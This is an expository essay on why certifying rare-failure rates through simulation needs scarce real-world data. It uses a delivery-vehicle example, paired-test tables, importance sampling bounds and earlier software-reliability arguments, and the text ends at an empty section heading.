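# Why measuring the gap between simulation and reality for rare failures requires scarce real data

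## Real and simulated failure rates and the gap between them

Simulation testing means running a system, such as a car's driving software or a robot's controller, in a computer model of the world. Engineers rely on it most for systems whose failures are dangerous and rare. A real test fleet may drive for years before it meets a particular hazard, while a simulator can reproduce that hazard thousands of times a day with nobody at risk. But a simulator only approximates roads, sensors, weather and people, so a system can fail in the simulator where it would succeed in reality, or the reverse. Researchers call the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real run the simulation-to-reality gap, or reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies that measure this gap or try to reduce it. About three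 quarters of them try to reduce it, and the survey warns that an improved simulator may still be too inaccurate to support the conclusion someone wants to draw from it.

Safety requirements often set a maximum rate for rare failures, such as one serious failure in a million trips, and a simulator can estimate the rate to compare with that limit. Whether the estimate holds for the real system depends on how simulated and real outcomes differ in the scenarios where failures occur. Real examples of those scenarios are scarce for the same reason that the failures are rare. The question is how much real testing is needed to measure the difference, and whether using the simulator still reduces the total amount of real testing.

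### Failure rates and clean test records

A scenario is one complete test case, such as a vehicle's trip or a robot's task. It covers everything outside the system, including the route, weather, traffic and any pedestrians who step into the road. The tester fixes some of these conditions and leaves others to chance. In actual use, some scenarios are common and others very rare, so there is a probability distribution over scenarios. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) calls this the operational scenario distribution and defines the quantity of interest as the probability of failure in a random scenario from it. That probability is the real failure rate, p_R. The simulated failure rate, p_S, is the probability that the simulated system fails in a random scenario from the same distribution. The assessor can define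 failure as a collision, a near miss or any other event, provided they fix the definition in advance and apply it to both the real and simulated systems.

Finding a failure does not establish how often it occurs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of an airliner's terrain warning system. Automated tests may find a combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain for which the warning comes too late, but the certification authority still needs to know how often that combination occurs across the fleet.

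In an invented example, a company wants to operate a driverless delivery vehicle, and the regulator allows at most one serious failure per million trips. The failure rate in the company's simulator is p_S = 0.2 per million trips, one fifth of the limit.

Without a simulator, the company could try to show that it meets the limit by driving. Suppose that the vehicle completes n independent trips with no serious failure. If the true probability of failure per trip is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value for which a clean record has only a 5% chance:

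(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n independent trials without an event, the probability of the event is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. The delivery company would need about 3 million real trips without a serious failure to support a rate of at most one per million. If one failure occurred, it would need about 4.7 million trips in total. The calculation assumes that the trips are representative of actual use and that the failure probability stays constant. Zhao and colleagues point out that software updates and changing surroundings can change that probability.

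### The four outcomes of a paired test

A paired test runs the same scenario in reality and in simulation to compare the outcomes. Both systems fail with probability b. A missed failure, in which only the real system fails, has probability m. A false alarm, in which only the simulated system fails, has probability a. In the remaining case, neither fails.

| | Simulated system fails | Simulated system succeeds | Total |
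|---|---|---|---|
| Real system fails | b (both fail) | m (missed failure) | p_R |
| Real system succeeds | a (false alarm) | 1 − b − m − a (both succeed) | 1 − p_R |
| Total | p_S | 1 − p_S | 1 |

The first row gives p_R = b + m, and the first column gives p_S = b + a. Subtracting one from the other removes b:

p_R = p_S + m − a

Since a cannot be negative, it follows that

p_R ≤ p_S + m

The identity holds for any simulator, crude or excellent, because it follows from how its terms are defined. The sizes of m and a vary from one simulator to another.

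For the delivery vehicle, the bound means that the company meets the limit of one per million if m is at most 0.8 per million. The table also gives a lower bound: p_R is at least m, because every missed failure is a real failure. The real rate is therefore between m and m + 0.2 per million. When the simulated rate is this low, almost all the remaining uncertainty about p_R is uncertainty about m.

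The bound leaves out a, which errs on the side of caution. A false alarm wastes engineering effort on a defect of the simulator, while a missed failure leaves a real hazard undetected. Zhao and colleagues consider false alarms tolerable in many cases and missed failures catastrophic. They also note that two estimated rates may be close even when the failures behind them are very different. In terms of the table, m and a can be equal and both large. Suppose that the delivery vehicle had a real failure rate of 0.2 per million, equal to its simulated rate, but failed in reality only in scenarios where the simulated vehicle succeeded. If engineers then repaired every failure found in simulation, p_S would drop to zero, but p_R might not change at all.

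One small set of paired tests with a real vehicle fills all four cells of the table. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues simulated 1,294 versions of an encounter in which a self-driving car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian hesitates in the road. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, which happened in 2% of the simulated versions. They then tested seven of the versions on a track in California, with 23 runs in total and a moving dummy as the pedestrian. Comparing each track run with the simulation of the same version gave 5 cases in which both were unsafe, 3 false alarms, 1 missed failure and 14 cases in which both were safe. The identity holds in counts: 6 real failures = 8 simulated failures + 1 missed failure − 3 false alarms.

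In the missed failure, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres away from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 metres. The counts are not an estimate of the failure rate on the road, because the team chose the versions deliberately and included two that had failed in simulation. To pair simulated runs with real ones, eight people spent half a day setting up the scenario and calibrating the equipment, and another half day on around 25 runs.

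Random behaviour can make the same scenario end differently on two runs, which makes paired results harder to interpret. When Fremont and colleagues tested one version that was unsafe in simulation on the track, two runs were unsafe and two were safe. Some missed failures and false alarms therefore come from chance rather than a defect of the simulator, although m − a still equals the difference between the two rates.

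Lambertenghi and colleagues ask for shared collections of paired runs that report the complete table, with separate figures for routine scenarios and for those near the boundary between passing and failing. A single agreement figure would hide the number of real failures that simulation missed, which is the cell that matters most for safety. In the track tests, simulation and reality agreed in 19 of 23 runs (83%), and this percentage would be the same if all four disagreements had been missed failures.

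### Response gap and exposure gap

The identity requires that both rates refer to the same distribution of scenarios. A simulator does not guarantee this. It has to generate its scenarios from some model of traffic, weather and behaviour, and the model may produce certain scenarios too often, too seldom or never. Let q be the failure rate that the simulator reports when it runs on its own scenarios. The total difference between reality and the simulator's report then splits into two parts:

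p_R − q = (p_R − p_S) + (p_S − q)

The first bracket equals m − a and is the response gap, the part of the discrepancy that comes from the system behaving differently in simulation than in reality in the same scenario. The second bracket is the exposure gap, which comes from generating scenarios at the wrong frequencies or leaving some out.

Suppose all the delivery vehicle's simulated failures in the invented example happen when a child runs out between parked cars in low sun. One real trip in 10,000 contains such an event, and the simulated vehicle fails in one of every 500 such events. Multiplying the two gives 0.2 failures per million trips. If the scenario generator produces the event in only one trip in 20,000, the simulated rate is 0.1 per million, even if every run perfectly copies what the real vehicle would do. If the generator never produces the event, the simulated rate is zero.

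Replaying a given scenario in simulation and in reality can reveal a response gap but not an exposure gap. Measuring the exposure gap requires real records of how often each kind of scenario occurs. Crash figures from the road also need exposure data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) stresses that a count of crashes is not an estimate of risk until somebody has defined the exposure behind it, such as the miles driven. The need is especially strong for collections of difficult test cases, since Lambertenghi and colleagues observe that scenarios selected to expose failures do not directly show how often those failures occur in operation. The figure of 0.2 per million for the delivery vehicle rests on the assumption that the company has the scenario frequencies right, so that q = p_S and only the response gap remains.

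### Why the simulated rate is cheap to estimate

At 0.2 failures per million, a simulator that draws trips at their natural frequencies produces one failure in every 5 million runs. Collecting 1,000 failures, enough to estimate p_S with a standard error of about 3%, would take 5 billion runs. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Each simulated failure counts with a weight,

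w = (probability of the scenario in actual use) / (probability of the scenario in the test sample)

A failure in a scenario that the tester draws 5,000 times too often thus counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The weight cancels the oversampling, so the average of the weighted failures over all runs equals p_S in expectation.

In the delivery example, the company could draw half of its simulated trips from ordinary conditions and half from trips with a child in low sun. One simulated trip in 1,000 would then end in failure, and each failure would carry a weight of about 0.0002. A million runs would yield 1,000 failures, as many as plain sampling would find in 5 billion runs.

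This saving depends on knowing where the simulated failures lie. If the test sample includes few or no scenarios from part of the simulated failure region (the set of scenarios in which the simulated system fails), a few failures with very large weights can dominate the estimate, or the estimate can be far too low because the sample contains no failures from that part. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to rare outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

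Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, deal with it by always drawing a share of the sample from ordinary conditions. If α is the share that comes from the suspected danger zone, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). This allows them to prove an upper bound that is valid for any finite number of runs N, with confidence 1 − β:

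p_S ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + [7 ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))] × 1/(1 − α)

Z is the average of the weighted failures, and V is their sample variance. Good targeting makes V small, which nearly eliminates the middle term, but it does not reduce the last term in the same way. The last term allows for failures outside the suspected zone that the sample missed by chance, and it shrinks only in proportion to 1/N.

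With α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, the last term is about 17/N. After a million runs it is still 17 per million, too large to verify a limit of one per million. About 170 million runs reduce it to 0.1 per million, and the company could then state that p_S is at most 0.3 per million. Plain sampling would do slightly better, since the same number of runs would produce about 34 failures, for which the standard binomial calculation gives a limit near 0.26 per million. At such low rates, the strict guarantee cancels the advantage of importance sampling. Dietrich and colleagues tried the method on a braking car and a small drone, which failed in roughly 1% of simulated runs. For the drone, a million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for plain sampling. The true simulated rate was about 1.37%.

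Even if the company simulates all 170 million trips, it needs only computing time. Many machines can share the work, and no run endangers anyone. This makes p_S easy to estimate, whichever method the company prefers.

Zhao and colleagues split the difference between a simulated estimate and a real one into three parts: the sampling error of the simulation, the sampling error of the real tests, and the bias of the simulator, which is the difference between the true values of p_S and p_R. Additional simulated runs reduce only the first. In their example, 500 road scenarios contain 17 near misses and 2,000 simulated scenarios contain 45, so the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points for the real rate and 0.3 for the simulated one. Unlimited simulation would remove the sampling error in the simulated rate, but not the 0.8-point error in the real rate or any bias in the simulator.

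In the delivery example, the bias is m − a. Simulating a billion trips at natural frequencies would determine p_S to within about 0.03 per million but would provide no information about m. The simulated trip ends normally in a missed failure, so only the real trip's outcome distinguishes a missed failure from the many trips on which nothing went wrong.

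## The argument that measuring the gap costs as much as testing the real system

Only real trials can reveal a missed failure, and rare failures take many trials to observe. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles self-driving cars would need. Road traffic in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years, because the estimate only becomes that precise after about 96 deaths. Google's test cars covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

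Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate that self-driving cars are safe before they go on sale, and that developers need other methods. Simulation is an obvious candidate, but measuring the gap between simulation and reality arguably requires as much test driving as the simulator was meant to replace.

### The five premises

1. The simulated failure rate plus a limit on the discrepancy gives an upper limit on the real failure rate.
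2. The discrepancy that matters here is m, the probability of a missed failure.
3. Every missed failure is a real failure, so m is itself the probability of a rare real event.
4. Without further assumptions, showing that m is at most some small value M takes about 3/M real trials without a missed failure.
5. Those trials already show how often the real system fails.

If all five hold, measuring the gap takes as much real testing as measuring the real failure rate directly, which makes the simulator redundant as evidence for that rate.

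Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, make premise 1 precise. They run a robot's controller in simulation n times and count the failures, k. The standard binomial method then gives an upper limit on the failure probability. This limit is the highest failure probability at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures in n runs is still at least δ, the error rate the user accepts. With no failures and δ = 0.05, this is the rule of three.

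The limit applies to the real robot only if the simulator represents it exactly, and Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that no simulator does. They therefore add a tolerance, α. Suppose that

p_R ≤ p_S + α

Then the ordinary limit plus α is a valid limit for the real robot, with the same confidence as before. For example, 1,000 simulated runs without a failure and a tolerance α of 5 percentage points give a limit of 0.3% + 5% = 5.3%. More simulated runs can reduce the 0.3%, but they can't bring the limit below α.

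Leaving out the tolerance becomes more dangerous with more simulation. Vincent and colleagues point out that a very precise bound is also more sensitive to a mismatch between simulation and reality. After a few runs, the bound is well above p_S and may happen to cover p_R too. After hundreds of millions of runs, it is just above p_S, so it is almost certain to be wrong if the real rate is noticeably higher.

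The user has to supply the tolerance, α. Vincent and colleagues give no procedure for measuring it and say that choosing it may be challenging. They tested the method on a simulated walking robot with tolerances of 0, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points. In place of reality they used a second version of the simulator, with a different amount of random variation in the robot's starting state, and ran it 10,000 times to find the "real" failure rate. The bound held with at least the promised confidence whenever the true difference was within the tolerance. A company with a physical vehicle can't find the true difference this way. The delivery vehicle in the running example (p_S = 0.2 per million trips, limit one per million) would also need a tolerance of 0.8 per million, nearly 200,000 times smaller than the largest one in the experiment.

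The tolerance covers m − a rather than m alone, so false alarms can offset missed failures. Premise 2 still holds for the delivery vehicle because a cannot exceed p_S, which limits the offset to 0.2 per million. A company still cannot justify a value for α without knowing how large m is.

### Three million trips against 3.75 million

Without its simulator, the delivery company needs about 3 million clean trips.

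In the paired method, the company records the conditions of every real trip, replays them in the simulator and counts the missed failures. To show that m is at most 0.8 per million, it needs 3/0.8 = 3.75 million real trips without a missed failure, a quarter more than direct testing requires.

For any limit L, direct testing takes about 3/L clean trips and the paired route takes about 3/(L − p_S). The paired route never takes fewer trips, and the number it takes grows quickly as the simulated rate p_S approaches L. If L is 1 per million, the paired route would take about 6 million trips with p_S at 0.5 per million and about 30 million with p_S at 0.9 per million.

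The company could try to lower the number by proving that some of its simulated failures are false alarms. In the best case, all of them are, so a = 0.2 per million and m can be as high as 1.0 per million without breaking the limit. The paired route then takes 3 million trips, the same as direct testing. But the simulator would be useless in that case, because none of the failures it predicts would happen in reality.

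Suppose the company completes 3.75 million paired trips and the vehicle has no serious failures. The paired calculation limits p_R to 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 per million, while the rule of three, applied directly to the same trips, limits it to 0.8 per million. The company gets a tighter limit by leaving the simulator out, as one would expect from premise 5.

Premise 5 has an exception. Suppose that the vehicle fails once in the 3.75 million trips and that the simulated vehicle fails in the same scenario. Direct testing then gives a limit of about 1.3 per million, which is too high, but the paired calculation still gives 1.0 because the simulator did not miss the failure. If the simulator were perfect and the real rate were 0.2 per million, the probability of at least one such failure would be 53%. Direct testing would need about 4.7 million trips to pass after one failure, so the simulator would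 save the company about a million trips.

### A proof with two worlds

The rule of three shows only that 3/M clean trials are enough to show that m is at most M. Comparing two possible worlds shows that, without further assumptions, no statistical method can do this with far fewer trials.

The simulator is the same program in both worlds, with a simulated failure rate of 0.2 per million. In world A, the real vehicle behaves exactly like the simulated one in every scenario, so m = 0 and p_R = 0.2 per million. World B is identical except for a set of scenarios, with total probability e, in which the simulated vehicle succeeds and the real one fails. For example, salt from winter roads might leave a film on the camera, an effect the simulator's designers never modelled. In world B, m = e and p_R = 0.2 per million + e. If e is just over 0.8 per million, the vehicle exceeds the limit.

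The company does not know which world it is in. It draws n real trips at random, runs as many simulations as it likes, and then applies some rule to decide whether the vehicle is acceptable.

The simulations cannot help it to decide, because their results have the same distribution in both worlds. Nor can any real trip outside the special set, since it ends the same way in both. Only a trip inside the set makes a difference, and the probability that n random trips all miss the set is

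(1 − e)^n

When they all miss it, the company holds the same data in world B as it would in world A, and it reaches the same verdict. A rule that always accepts the safe vehicle of world A will therefore accept the dangerous vehicle of world B with a probability of at least (1 − e)^n. To keep this probability down to 5%, the company needs

(1 − e)^n ≤ 0.05, and hence n ≥ 3/e (approximately)

With e at 0.8 per million, this is 3.75 million trips, the same as before. The company would still have at least a 92% chance of accepting the dangerous vehicle after 100,000 trips, and at least a 45% chance after a million. The formula does not include the number of simulated runs.

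A rule that sometimes rejects the safe vehicle can use fewer real trips. If it accepts the vehicle in world A with probability c, it accepts the one in world B with probability at least c − 1 + (1 − e)^n. For c = 0.9, the company needs at least 1.9/e trips, or about 2.4 million. Direct testing needs 3 million trips instead of 3.75 million because it also sometimes rejects a safe vehicle. A vehicle with a real failure rate of 0.2 per million trips would fail at least once in 3 million trips, and so be rejected, 45% of the time.

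The proof assumes that the company cannot rule out world B. If it could rule out in advance every set of scenarios in which the real vehicle fails unexpectedly, it would need no real trips. Premise 4 therefore needs the words "without further assumptions", and anyone who claims to need fewer trials has to explain what rules out world B.

### Choosing the tests instead of drawing them at random

Random trips are an inefficient way to find a small set of scenarios, because most trips repeat ordinary conditions. A test engineer would instead choose the scenarios and stage them on a track. A version of the two-worlds proof also applies to these staged tests.

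We can divide the scenarios in which the simulated vehicle succeeds into cells, each with probability e. Since the simulated vehicle almost always succeeds, there are about 1/e cells. In world B, the real vehicle fails in every scenario in one cell, and this cell is equally likely to be any of them. The engineer may choose which cell to test each time, using all earlier results and any amount of simulation.

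Until a test falls in the bad cell, every result is the same as it would have been in world A. The earlier results thus contain no hint about where the bad cell is, except that it is not among the cells already tested. After n tests the engineer has examined at most n of the 1/e cells, so the probability of having missed the bad one is at least

1 − ne

With e at 0.8 per million, there are 1.25 million cells. A programme of 1,000 carefully chosen tests has at least a 99.9% chance of missing the bad cell. To find it with 95% probability, the engineer has to test 95% of the cells, or about 1.19 million. This is roughly a third of the 3.75 million random trips, and the number is lower only because the engineer never tests the same cell twice. The 1.19 million figure assumes that the engineer can stage any cell at will and that one test is enough to expose the failure.

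The engineer needs fewer tests if something is known about the bad cell's location. Suppose that good physical reasons confine it to 1,000 of the 1.25 million cells, such as those with salt on the road and the sun low in front. About 950 tests would then be enough. The engineer chooses tests just as freely in both cases, so the entire reduction comes from the physical knowledge. Using the simulator to choose real tests similarly requires knowing that real failures occur where the simulator predicts danger.

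### The same argument in software reliability

Software engineers went through a similar debate in the early 1990s over computers in aircraft, trains and nuclear plants. Civil aircraft had to meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer can conclude when a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. They used Bayesian statistics, which combine the evidence with the observer's prior belief. For an observer who starts in complete ignorance, the probability that the program runs for another t hours without failing is

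t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give even odds that the next 1,000 hours will also be failure-free. Even odds on a billion further hours require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

An observer with prior knowledge can do better. In Littlewood and Strigini's general formula, two numbers, a′ and b, represent the prior belief, and the probability becomes [(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)] to the power a′. When a′ = 1, the program has an even chance of surviving for a further b + t₀ hours, so b works like a credit of failure-free hours granted before testing begins. An observer who wants even odds of surviving a million hours but will test for only a thousand must start with a credit of 999,000 hours, which means that almost all the final confidence comes from the prior belief.

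A simulated failure rate could supply such a credit. The company would have to say how many real trips a billion simulated trips count as, which depends on how often the simulator misses a real failure. The Bayesian calculation does not solve the problem of m, but it shows how much of the conclusion depends on trusting the simulator.

The company might try to justify the credit with the simulator's track record on earlier vehicles. Littlewood and Strigini considered the equivalent claim for software development methods. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no knowledge of its success rate, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A simulator that had been right about all ten earlier vehicles would have a probability of 11/12 of being right about the next, which leaves about an 8% chance of an error of unknown size. The formula also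 assumes that the new vehicle resembles the old ones. The company could know that the simulator was right about the earlier vehicles only if somebody had measured their real failure rates, which would have taken the full amount of real-world testing for each vehicle.

The closest earlier argument to the five premises concerns backup software. Engineers hoped to build extremely reliable systems by having separate teams write three versions of a program and having the computer take a majority vote of their outputs. The system then fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in 10¹² inputs. Engineers would then need to test each version only enough to establish the one-in-a-million rate, and could calculate the system's failure rate from that.

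*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines the assumption that software versions fail independently. Adapting an argument by Miller, it writes the system's failure probability as the sum of two parts. The first is an estimate made by multiplying the versions' individual failure rates, which takes comparatively little testing. The second is a set of correction terms that are zero if the versions fail independently and otherwise depend on how often two versions fail together. But two versions failing together is a system failure, so in a reliable system it must be at least as rare as the system's permitted failures. Measuring its rate directly therefore means facing what Butler and Finelli call "the original life-testing problem". Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion about measuring the dependence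 between versions.

The simulated failure rate serves as the easily obtained estimate, and m serves as the correction. Both are probabilities of events that cannot be more frequent than the failure the engineers want to rule out, so observing those events takes as long as observing the failure.

Testing a complete system shows how long this can take. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, Butler and Finelli put the expected time to the first failure at more than a million years with one test copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

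They also show how a long clean record can mislead. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and that joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. If the versions failed independently, there would be only about three joint failures in 10 billion hours. In 100 years of testing, the engineers would most likely see no joint failure. They might take this as confirmation that the versions are independent, and they would then underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300. A company would make a similar mistake if it saw no missed failures in 100,000 trips and concluded that its simulator misses nothing.

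It is sometimes easy to expose a bad assumption, such as the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independent failures would produce. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, which was often enough to reveal the excess. Butler and Finelli stress that such experiments can disprove a model but can never prove it right for extremely reliable software, because the experimenters would see no joint failures to analyse.

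Butler and Finelli acknowledged that measuring each correction term may not be the only way to establish that a system is safe, even though the terms must be small in a safe system. Someone might find a formula that contains only quantities engineers can measure with a moderate amount of testing. They thought this very unlikely for backup software, because programming errors come from human reasoning and follow no known law. A vehicle's brakes and sensors obey physical laws, so the prospects for a simulator may be better, at least for the parts of the gap that come from physics.

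The lowest failure rate an assessor can support depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget for testing. Looking back on their earlier work after nearly two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which nobody can validate software. They had set no such limit, and thought it absurd to apply one figure to all systems.

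### Where the conclusion holds

The argument justifies the word "redundant" only for certifying a low failure rate for a black box, meaning a system about which the assessor uses no information except the scenarios and their outcomes. Simulation has other uses that do not depend on an upper limit for m.

Engineers who look for faults need only one convincing example of each. If the simulated vehicle hits a child who runs out between parked cars, they can stage the scenario on a track with a dummy, as in the tests by Fremont and colleagues, and see whether the real vehicle does the same. If it does, they can repair the fault without knowing how often it would have caused an accident.

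Comparing two designs is also easier than certifying one. The difference between their real failure rates equals the difference between their simulated rates plus the difference between their gaps. If the simulator's errors are the same for both designs, the gaps cancel. Suppose design A fails at 2.0 per million in simulation and design B at 0.2, and the simulator misses a further 0.5 per million for each, with no false alarms. The real rates are then 2.5 and 0.7. The company would be right to choose B, even though B's simulated rate is less than a third of its real rate. The choice would be wrong only if B had over 1.8 more missed failures per million than A. That is possible, but a large difference in simulation leaves more room for error than a small one.

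Simulation saves the most real testing when it is used to reject a bad system. Suppose that a vehicle fails 50 times per million trips in simulation. The company picks 20 of these failures at random, in proportion to how often their scenarios occur in actual use, and stages them in reality. The real vehicle fails in 10 of the 20. With 95% confidence, at least 30% of the simulated failures are real, so the real failure rate is at least 15 per million trips, far above the limit of one per million. These 20 tests are enough to reject the vehicle, whereas ordinary driving would produce a failure only about once in 40,000 trips at a real rate of 25 per million.

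This works because all false alarms lie among the simulated failures, and the simulator can produce as many of those as the company wants to test. Missed failures lie somewhere among the simulated successes, which make up nearly all scenarios. A few real tests guided by the simulator can therefore provide evidence that a system is dangerous, but they can't provide evidence that it is safe without an additional assumption.

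The argument also matters less when failures are fairly common or the system is pure software. When failures are fairly common, direct testing is practical and the company has less need of a substitute. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million failure-free miles would be enough to demonstrate acceptable rates of injuries and crashes, though not of deaths. For pure software, a test computer can sometimes run the actual program on realistic inputs much faster than they arrive in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program with one input a day, and a test time of a tenth of a second per input, could be tested to their strictest target in about 1.3 years. A flight control system, with ten or more inputs per second, would need over a million years. These tests run the real system, so they count as real trials as long as the inputs are right. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought that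 fast, cheap computers had made very extensive testing of this kind feasible, but that the main doubt was now about the test equipment and the program that decides whether each output is correct.

### Which premise each reply denies

Premises 1 and 3 follow from the definitions of the failure rates and of a missed failure, so a critic of the argument has to dispute one of the other three.

Supporters of paired tests deny premise 5, because they expect real trials to reveal more about p_R when each one has a simulated counterpart. Three other replies deny premise 4. Testing the real system mainly where the simulator predicts danger assumes that the failures it misses are concentrated there. Validating the simulator part by part relies on errors that are common enough to measure, and assumes that these errors determine how often the whole simulation misses a failure. Using near misses and accident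 records assumes that these events have a known relation to the failures in question. The simplest reply is that the simulator agrees closely with reality in everyday tests. This denies premise 2, because it treats general agreement, rather than the probability of a missed failure, as the measure that matters.

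## Why agreement in ordinary conditions says little about failures

A good simulator usually agrees with reality on ordinary trips. The simulated vehicle takes nearly the same path as the real one, brakes at nearly the same point and stops at nearly the same distance from an obstacle. This agreement is weak evidence that the simulator reproduces failures correctly, because a small discrepancy can have several explanations, and most of them are compatible with a simulator that misses every real failure.

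### Average, quantile and local discrepancy

Suppose the company compares margins. The margin of a trip measures how far the vehicle was from failing. Here it is the smallest distance between the vehicle and any obstacle, so a margin of zero is a collision. The discrepancy in a scenario is the difference between the real and simulated margins.

The company can average the discrepancy over all trips or report a quantile, such as the value that the discrepancy stays below on 95% of trips. It can also measure the discrepancy only in the real failure region, the set of scenarios in which the real vehicle fails. The simplest measure of this local discrepancy is m/p_R, the share of real failures that the simulator misses.

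Suppose a vehicle never fails in simulation, and its real and simulated margins differ by 2 centimetres on all but one trip in 100,000. On that trip, road salt has left a film on the real camera, and the real vehicle hits a child in the road. The simulated vehicle stops 1.5 metres from the child.

| Measure of discrepancy | Value |
|---|---|
| Average over all trips | 2.0015 cm |
| 95% quantile | 2 cm |
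| 99.99% quantile | 2 cm |
| Average over the worst 5% of trips | 2.03 cm |
| Share of real failures missed | 100% |

This vehicle fails on 10 trips per million, ten times the regulator's limit in the running example. Only the last row of the table shows any sign of this. The same problem can also go unnoticed when simulated and real driving measurements are highly correlated.

A small average discrepancy only weakly limits how often large errors occur. If the discrepancy averages 2 centimetres, it can reach 1.5 metres on at most 2/150 of trips, or about 13,000 per million, because otherwise those trips alone would push the average above 2 centimetres. To lower this limit to one trip per million, the company would need an average discrepancy of 0.0015 millimetres.

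Comparing outcomes instead of distances gives a more useful average. The average disagreement is then the rate of missed failures, m, plus the rate of false alarms, a, so m cannot be larger than m + a. But this limit helps only if it is about as small as the permitted failure rate. If simulation and reality agree on 99.99% of trips, for example, there could still be 100 missed failures per million trips.

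Like the agreement figure for the track tests, the disagreement rate mixes missed failures with false alarms. Two companies' simulators could each disagree with reality once per thousand trips, so both companies could truthfully claim 99.9% agreement. If all of the first company's disagreements are false alarms, its vehicle might fail 1,000.2 times per million trips in simulation but only 0.2 times in reality, which meets the limit. If all of the second company's disagreements are missed failures, its vehicle might fail 0.2 times per million trips in simulation but 1,000.2 times in reality, a thousand times the limit.

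### What 10,000 trips without a disagreement prove

Suppose the delivery company drives 10,000 ordinary trips, replays each one in its simulator and finds no disagreement. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on m, the rate of failures the simulator misses, is 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million. Missed failures alone could therefore occur at up to 300 times the permitted rate.

Even the limit of 300 per million holds only if the trips are a random sample of actual use. Companies often test in easier conditions first. If 1% of actual trips take place in snow and the company tested only on dry roads, the paired trips provide no evidence about that 1%. The real vehicle could fail on every snowy trip while the simulated one succeeds, so the upper limit on m rises to about 10,300 per million.

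### Quantile curves

An average can hide rare but serious errors, so *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Lin, Wang and Iyengar, 2025) estimates the entire range of quantiles instead. The paper mainly applies this method to language models that imitate survey respondents, comparing four models with human answers to the World Values Survey. The mathematics applies to any simulator, as long as the scenarios are independent random draws.

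To apply the method to the delivery vehicle, the company would draw K scenarios at random and run each one several times in reality and in simulation. It needs several real runs per scenario to estimate the probability that the real vehicle fails in each one. A single run is not enough because, if half of all single runs fail, the vehicle might have an even chance of failing in every scenario, or it might always fail in half of them and never in the rest.

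A few runs only narrow the failure probability down to a range. If the real vehicle passes ten runs out of ten, its failure probability in that scenario could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. The company uses the worst value in the range, so if the simulated vehicle never fails in this scenario, it records a discrepancy of 26 percentage points. It then sorts the K worst-case discrepancies and reads off the quantiles. Because some ranges will miss the true value, it reads each quantile at a slightly higher position. For the 95% quantile, with ranges at 95% confidence, it takes the value at position 95.25%.

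Lin and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − δ, the discrepancy in a new random scenario stays below the estimated quantile for level τ with a probability of at least τ − ε, where

ε = √(ln(6/δ)/(2K)) + 1/K + (1/γ) × √(2 ln(3K/δ)/K)

Here γ is the average confidence level of the ranges. With 10,000 scenarios, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, ε is about 0.07. Even at the top of the curve, where τ is close to 1, the guarantee leaves out up to 7% of scenarios, or 70,000 trips per million. If a vehicle fails on 10 trips per million, all of those failures could be among the trips left out. Since ε shrinks only with the square root of K, reducing it to 0.8 per million would take more than 150 trillion scenarios.

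The formula requires so many scenarios partly because it covers all quantiles at once. A company that cares only about extremes could use the largest discrepancy among its K scenarios. If it could measure each discrepancy exactly, then with 95% confidence at most 3/K of all scenarios would exceed this value, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. For 10,000 scenarios, this again leaves out up to 300 per million. To leave out no more than 0.8 per million, the company would need 3.75 million scenarios, as many as it needed when it counted missed failures.

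Quantile curves are therefore good for comparing simulators on typical and moderately unusual scenarios. For failures rarer than the uncovered fraction, the company has to make assumptions about scenarios it has not sampled.

### Why errors tend to collect near failures

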